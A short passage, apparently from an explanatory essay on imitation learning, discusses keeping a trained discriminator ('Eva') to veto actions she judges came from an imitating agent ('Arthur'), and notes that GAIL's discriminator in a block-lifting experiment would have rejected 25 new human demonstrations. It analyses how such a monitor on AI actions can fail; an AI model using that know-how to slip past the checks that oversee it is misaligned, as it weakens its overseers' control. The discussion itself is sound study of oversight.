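He also suggests keeping Eva after training and rejecting any action she thinks probably came from Arthur. This would work only if she recognised human behaviour she had not seen before. In the block-lifting experiment, GAIL's discriminator would have rejected the 25 new human demonstrations.
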